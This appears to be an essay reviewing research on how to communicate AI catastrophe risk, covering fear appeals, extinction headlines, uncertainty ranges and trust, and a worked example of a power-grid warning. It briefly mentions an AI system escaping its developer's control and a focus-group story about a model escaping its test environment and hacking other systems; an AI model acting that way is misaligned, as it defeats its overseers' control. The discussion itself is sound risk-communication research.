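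None of this research concerned AI, and about 80 percent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analyzed were about health. People can get a vaccine or stop smoking, but hardly anyone can protect themselves individually from an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The closest comparison is with messages about the environment and society, for which Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 from only 13 samples. Bigsby and Albarracín, who counted intentions and behavior but not attitudes, found 0.06. Someone planning an AI campaign should therefore expect a smaller effect than the overall averages suggest. The advice to include an effective response applies more readily to AI, because people have little reason to support a measure they think is useless.

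Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, but individual messages can backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one article measured behavior. In that experiment, a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than one without the fear appeal.

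### Extinction headlines and present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line the philosopher Huw Price quotes and disputes in *Big bang, low bar*. Part of the complaint is that people who hear about extinction will care less about the harms AI is already causing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content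 but not style.

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently change concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

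This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make individuals lose interest in bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about years of alarming coverage, since participants answered soon after reading. Participants could also give both dangers high ratings, whereas a legislature with limited time has to choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions, so the argument that concern about extinction crowds out other priorities in institutions remains untested.

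### Which AI messages move people

Concern about a catastrophe doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

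The ranking compares themes only with one another, so one of them has to come last. It doesn't show whether a message about extinction works better than no message, or whether people would really sign the petition. The results also depend on how individual messages are worded. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's result.

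Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people reject messages about extinction partly because reminders of death make them defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found no support for related predictions, since fear appeals that used the word "death" did not work reliably better or worse than those that didn't. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which fits the finding about personal risk better. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but an AI takeover is unlike anything most people have experienced.

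Making the danger seem closer in time may not help either. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people given the early dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given the late one. Together, the three groups given dates worried more than the control group, but they did not show more support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. ScienceBlog reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry about job losses in the next decade than the 2026 forecast, perhaps because people found it more believable. AI has advanced a lot since then, so an early date might seem more believable now.

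In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about existential risk raised people's estimates of the danger the most, but a hopeful one produced the most support for regulating AI. The hopeful message also made people more confident that regulation would work, which is consistent with evidence from health campaigns. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The right tone may depend on whether the writer wants people to understand a danger, back a particular law or stop something altogether.

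Good news about AI can change opinions on policy too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants a positive account of AI's effect on the environment. The account made them more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidize the technology. The experiment was not about catastrophes, but it suggests that leaving out severe outcomes can also affect an audience's policy opinions.

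The largest shift followed a much longer message, a Harvard book talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees' median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. According to the abstract, the question was about unimpeded AI development, so the 70 percent is not a forecast of what will happen if governments intervene. Only 89 people completed both surveys, all of them had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. An hour or more of argument can change the views of an interested audience, but the result doesn't show how the talk would affect people who wouldn't have chosen to attend.

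Much of the public may not need persuading that AI deserves attention. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that they knew little about AI, expected it to harm workers and wanted governments to intervene. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, a majority preferred safety measures to either a ban or no rules. The institute campaigns on AI safety, and answers to such questions depend heavily on which alternatives the survey offers. But if many people are already worried and want action, a campaigner may achieve more by explaining a specific measure than by making them more afraid.

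The consultancy Engagious recommends starting with familiar problems. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups recorded their reactions to messages as they heard them. The firm concluded that the best story began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophes. This is a plausible way to connect a distant danger to something people know, but focus groups are too small to establish how well it works. A smooth story can also make the future catastrophes seem as well supported by evidence as the familiar problems.

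### What a range does to trust

Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In one of the online experiments, participants read a news report about a fall in British unemployment, and the wording of the key figure affected their trust.

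| Wording | Did people see the figure as more uncertain? | Did they trust the figure less? |
|---|---|---|
| "by an estimated 116,000" | No | No |
| "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | Yes | No |
| "by between 17,000 and 215,000" | Yes | Yes |
| "by 116,000 (±99,000)" | Yes | Yes |
| 116,000, but "could be somewhat higher or lower", with an explicit mention of uncertainty | Yes | Yes |

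Compared with reading only that unemployment fell by 116,000, reading a range with a best estimate made people aware of the uncertainty without detectably lowering their trust. The same range without a best estimate did lower trust. The word "estimated" had no effect because people didn't seem to notice it.

Across the four online experiments, giving a numerical range with a best estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and stating the uncertainty explicitly in words lowered it by 0.55. The range had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the verbal statement lowered that trust slightly. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 percent. Some versions also gave a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted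 it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people and found that including a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. Individual reactions vary, though. In several older American studies covered by the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 percent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8 and 20 percent took it as a sign of the opposite.

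It is sensible to trust an uncertain number a little less, so a small loss of trust shouldn't deter anyone from giving a range. It is less clear whether these results apply to AI. The top of the unemployment range was almost 13 times the bottom, so the width of AI risk ranges alone doesn't rule out the comparison. Uncertainty also had the same effects on people with positive and negative views of immigration, which suggests that ranges can work on a divisive subject. But these experiments concerned current facts that official statisticians measure with established methods, while estimates of an AI catastrophe are personal judgments about the future. Readers may react much worse to a wide range when they doubt that the forecaster knows anything.

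The best evidence about forecasts comes from climate science. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed a representative sample of Americans a prediction of sea-level rise. Everyone read the best estimate, some also read a worst case, and others also read both a best and a worst case. Giving both ends increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of the message, but adding only the worst case did not.

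The benefit disappeared when the message with both ends of the range also included a statement that nobody could predict the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the result to AI. Physics helps set limits on the uncertainty about sea levels, whereas an honest forecaster of AI risk often has to admit that the whole range might be wrong. Leaving out that admission to gain trust would be misleading. The forecaster can at least be specific about what the range leaves out, such as a war between the major powers.

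### How people read the two ends

In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that people differ substantially in how likely they think the middle of a range is compared with its ends. One reader of "1 to 15 percent" might treat every value as equally likely, while another might assume that the truth is probably near 8. Adding a best estimate made more people see the middle as likelier than the ends, and simple graphs made people's interpretations more similar. Stating a best estimate also corrects readers who would otherwise assume 8 when the forecaster meant 4.

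People may also read a range however suits them. van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which Americans' existing views on climate change and gun laws influenced which parts of an ambiguous range they thought most likely. Given a range of "1 to 15 percent", an AI executive could similarly quote the 1 and a campaigner the 15 without misquoting it.

When experts disagree about a risk, people also tend to give too much weight to the higher estimate. The economist Kip Viscusi found this in *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (1997), which surveyed people who had received conflicting estimates of an environmental health risk. If two equally credible experts put a risk at 1 percent and 9 percent, a reader who weights them equally would estimate 5 percent, while one who leans toward the higher figure might estimate 7 percent. The possibility that the higher figure is right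 can justify taking more precautions, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate from 5 percent to 7 percent.

Someone who wants to believe that AI is safe can be drawn toward the alarming estimate by the first tendency and away from it by motivated reading. Motivated reading should matter most where people already have strong political loyalties. Boffa and colleagues note that AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, so the pull toward the alarming estimate may be the more common problem for now. This is a guess, since neither line of research has been repeated with AI forecasts. Repeating them would be useful because news reports about AI often give two experts' numbers side by side.

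### One warning written three ways

Suppose a government is worried that criminals will use AI agents to attack the power grid. All the numbers below are invented. The first version gives only the worst case:

> AI agents could soon black out a million homes for a week, with hospitals in darkness and old people freezing to death.

Research on fear appeals suggests that a message describing deaths from AI, with no probability and no suggested response, should raise concern a little. Without a suggested response, it is likely to affect what people do less than it could, and more detail about the deaths would probably add nothing. Hoes and Gilardi's results give little reason to expect that readers will stop caring about other harms from AI. But readers have to guess the probability, and those who react strongly to the image of the deaths may ignore probability altogether. Officials can't use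 the message to decide how much to spend, because it doesn't tell them how likely the outcome is.

The second version gives only an interval:

> There is a 1 to 15 percent chance that an AI-run cyberattack will cut power to a million homes for a week by the end of 2031.

This version is more informative, but the unemployment experiment suggests that people will trust it less than if it included a best estimate. Some will focus on only one end of the range. It is also of limited use to an official. If a precaution is justified only when the chance is above 5 percent, the interval includes values on both sides of that threshold. Like the first version, it also doesn't mention anything people could do.

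The third version adds a central estimate, the conditions behind each end, and an action:

> There is about a 4 percent chance, or 1 in 25, that an AI-run cyberattack will cut power to a million homes for a week by the end of 2031. If electricity companies install offline backup controls by 2028, we put the chance at about 1 percent. If they don't, and AI agents improve quickly, we put it at about 15 percent. In exercises, companies with these controls restored power within a day. Parliament votes in March on whether to require them, and you can tell your representative what you think.

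Each addition has some support. Howe and colleagues' results favor giving both ends of the range, the British experiments favor including a best estimate, and the research on fear appeals favors recommending a response with evidence that it works. Contacting a representative is also a one-time action, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended one-time actions.

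The conditions are included mainly because they turn a vague range into a claim about what the backup controls achieve and make it harder to quote one end without the reason for it. The writer should check that the numbers are consistent. For example, there might be a 60 percent chance that the companies install the controls in time, a 15 percent chance that they don't and AI agents improve quickly, and a 25 percent chance that they don't and AI agents improve slowly. If the risk in that last case is 4.6 percent, the overall chance is 4 percent.

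The third version's drawback is its length. A newspaper may well cut it down to "15 percent chance of AI blackout", so the first sentence of any press release should give the central estimate and the action. Readers may also find five numbers confusing and remember none of them. Nobody has tested this combination on an AI risk, so the prediction that it would do best combines results from experiments on other subjects.

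Researchers could test the three versions fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read one of them or none, then asking how likely the attack is, whether they trust the forecast and whether they support the controls. They should ask again a month later to see what people remember. They would need about 700 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations between any two groups. The best version would leave most readers with an estimate near 4 percent and an accurate idea of what the controls do, even if another version frightened them more.

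### False alarms and missing warnings

If the forecast of 4 percent is right, there is a 24 in 25 chance that the attack won't happen. If it doesn't, people who read only the first version will have good reason in 2032 to think the government was wrong. Readers of the third version will have been told what to expect, though some will still feel misled. Newspapers treated a later date for automated coding as a retreat from "AI doom" even though they had access to the full forecasts.

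False alarms can do damage. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine slightly increased the risk of a paralyzing nerve disorder. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms.

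Probabilities can help people cope with false alarms. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. People who received advice with many false alarms followed it less and made worse decisions. Slightly reducing the false alarms didn't help much, but telling people the probability of freezing did. This supports putting a probability in an AI warning, but the participants saw many nights of weather and could learn what the numbers meant. The public may learn the outcome of only a handful of AI warnings, and a warning about extinction by 2100 can't be proved false in the lifetime of most adults who read it.

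Understating a risk is also dangerous. In March 2009, after months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a senior civil protection official told a television interviewer that there was no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Courts convicted the official of manslaughter because his reassurance had led some residents to stay indoors. An appeals court acquitted the scientists who had advised the government. They could not have predicted the earthquake, and a truthful message would have been that a large one was unlikely but possible.

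Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Like a grower who protects a crop from frost, a government that correctly weighs costs against expected losses will often pay to prepare for disasters that don't happen. This justifies telling people about unlikely catastrophes, but not exaggerating how likely they are. A government that exaggerates will find it harder to get a response to its next warning, which may concern something worse.

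### What officials and the public need

Officials and the public have different decisions to make. A minister considering the backup controls needs to know what they cost, how much they would reduce the risk, how long they take to install, and what sign would show that the danger is growing. Most residents can't act on that information. They need to know what might happen to them, whether someone is dealing with it, and whether they should keep spare batteries and drinking water at home.

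There is very little evidence about how officials react to different kinds of AI warning. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have surveyed political decision-makers much less often than the public or AI experts. It found only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about technologies such as self-driving cars. Opinion surveys also don't show whether officials make better decisions when they see a range instead of a single number.

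Experts and officials may need the underlying concepts explained as well as the numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. Learning about the ideas may have made people more concerned, or people who were already concerned may have read more about them. Either way, a skilled engineer may need an explanation of "loss of control" before an estimate of its probability is useful.

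Members of the public also differ in how they respond to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups in which women looked at a graph of how much mammograms reduce deaths from breast cancer. Those with less education found the confidence interval confusing and trusted the information less, while those with more education generally wanted the interval included. A short message with one central estimate and a link to the full range could serve both groups, provided the message doesn't make the forecast sound more certain than it is.

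A government can reasonably write separate documents for officials and the public, as Britain does with its classified risk assessment and its public register. Some details have to stay secret, such as which substations are easiest to attack. Both documents should give the same probability and worst case unless there is a specific security reason to differ. If a journalist discovers that ministers were working with a 4 percent estimate while public posters showed a blackout without saying how likely it was, people will have good reason to distrust later warnings.
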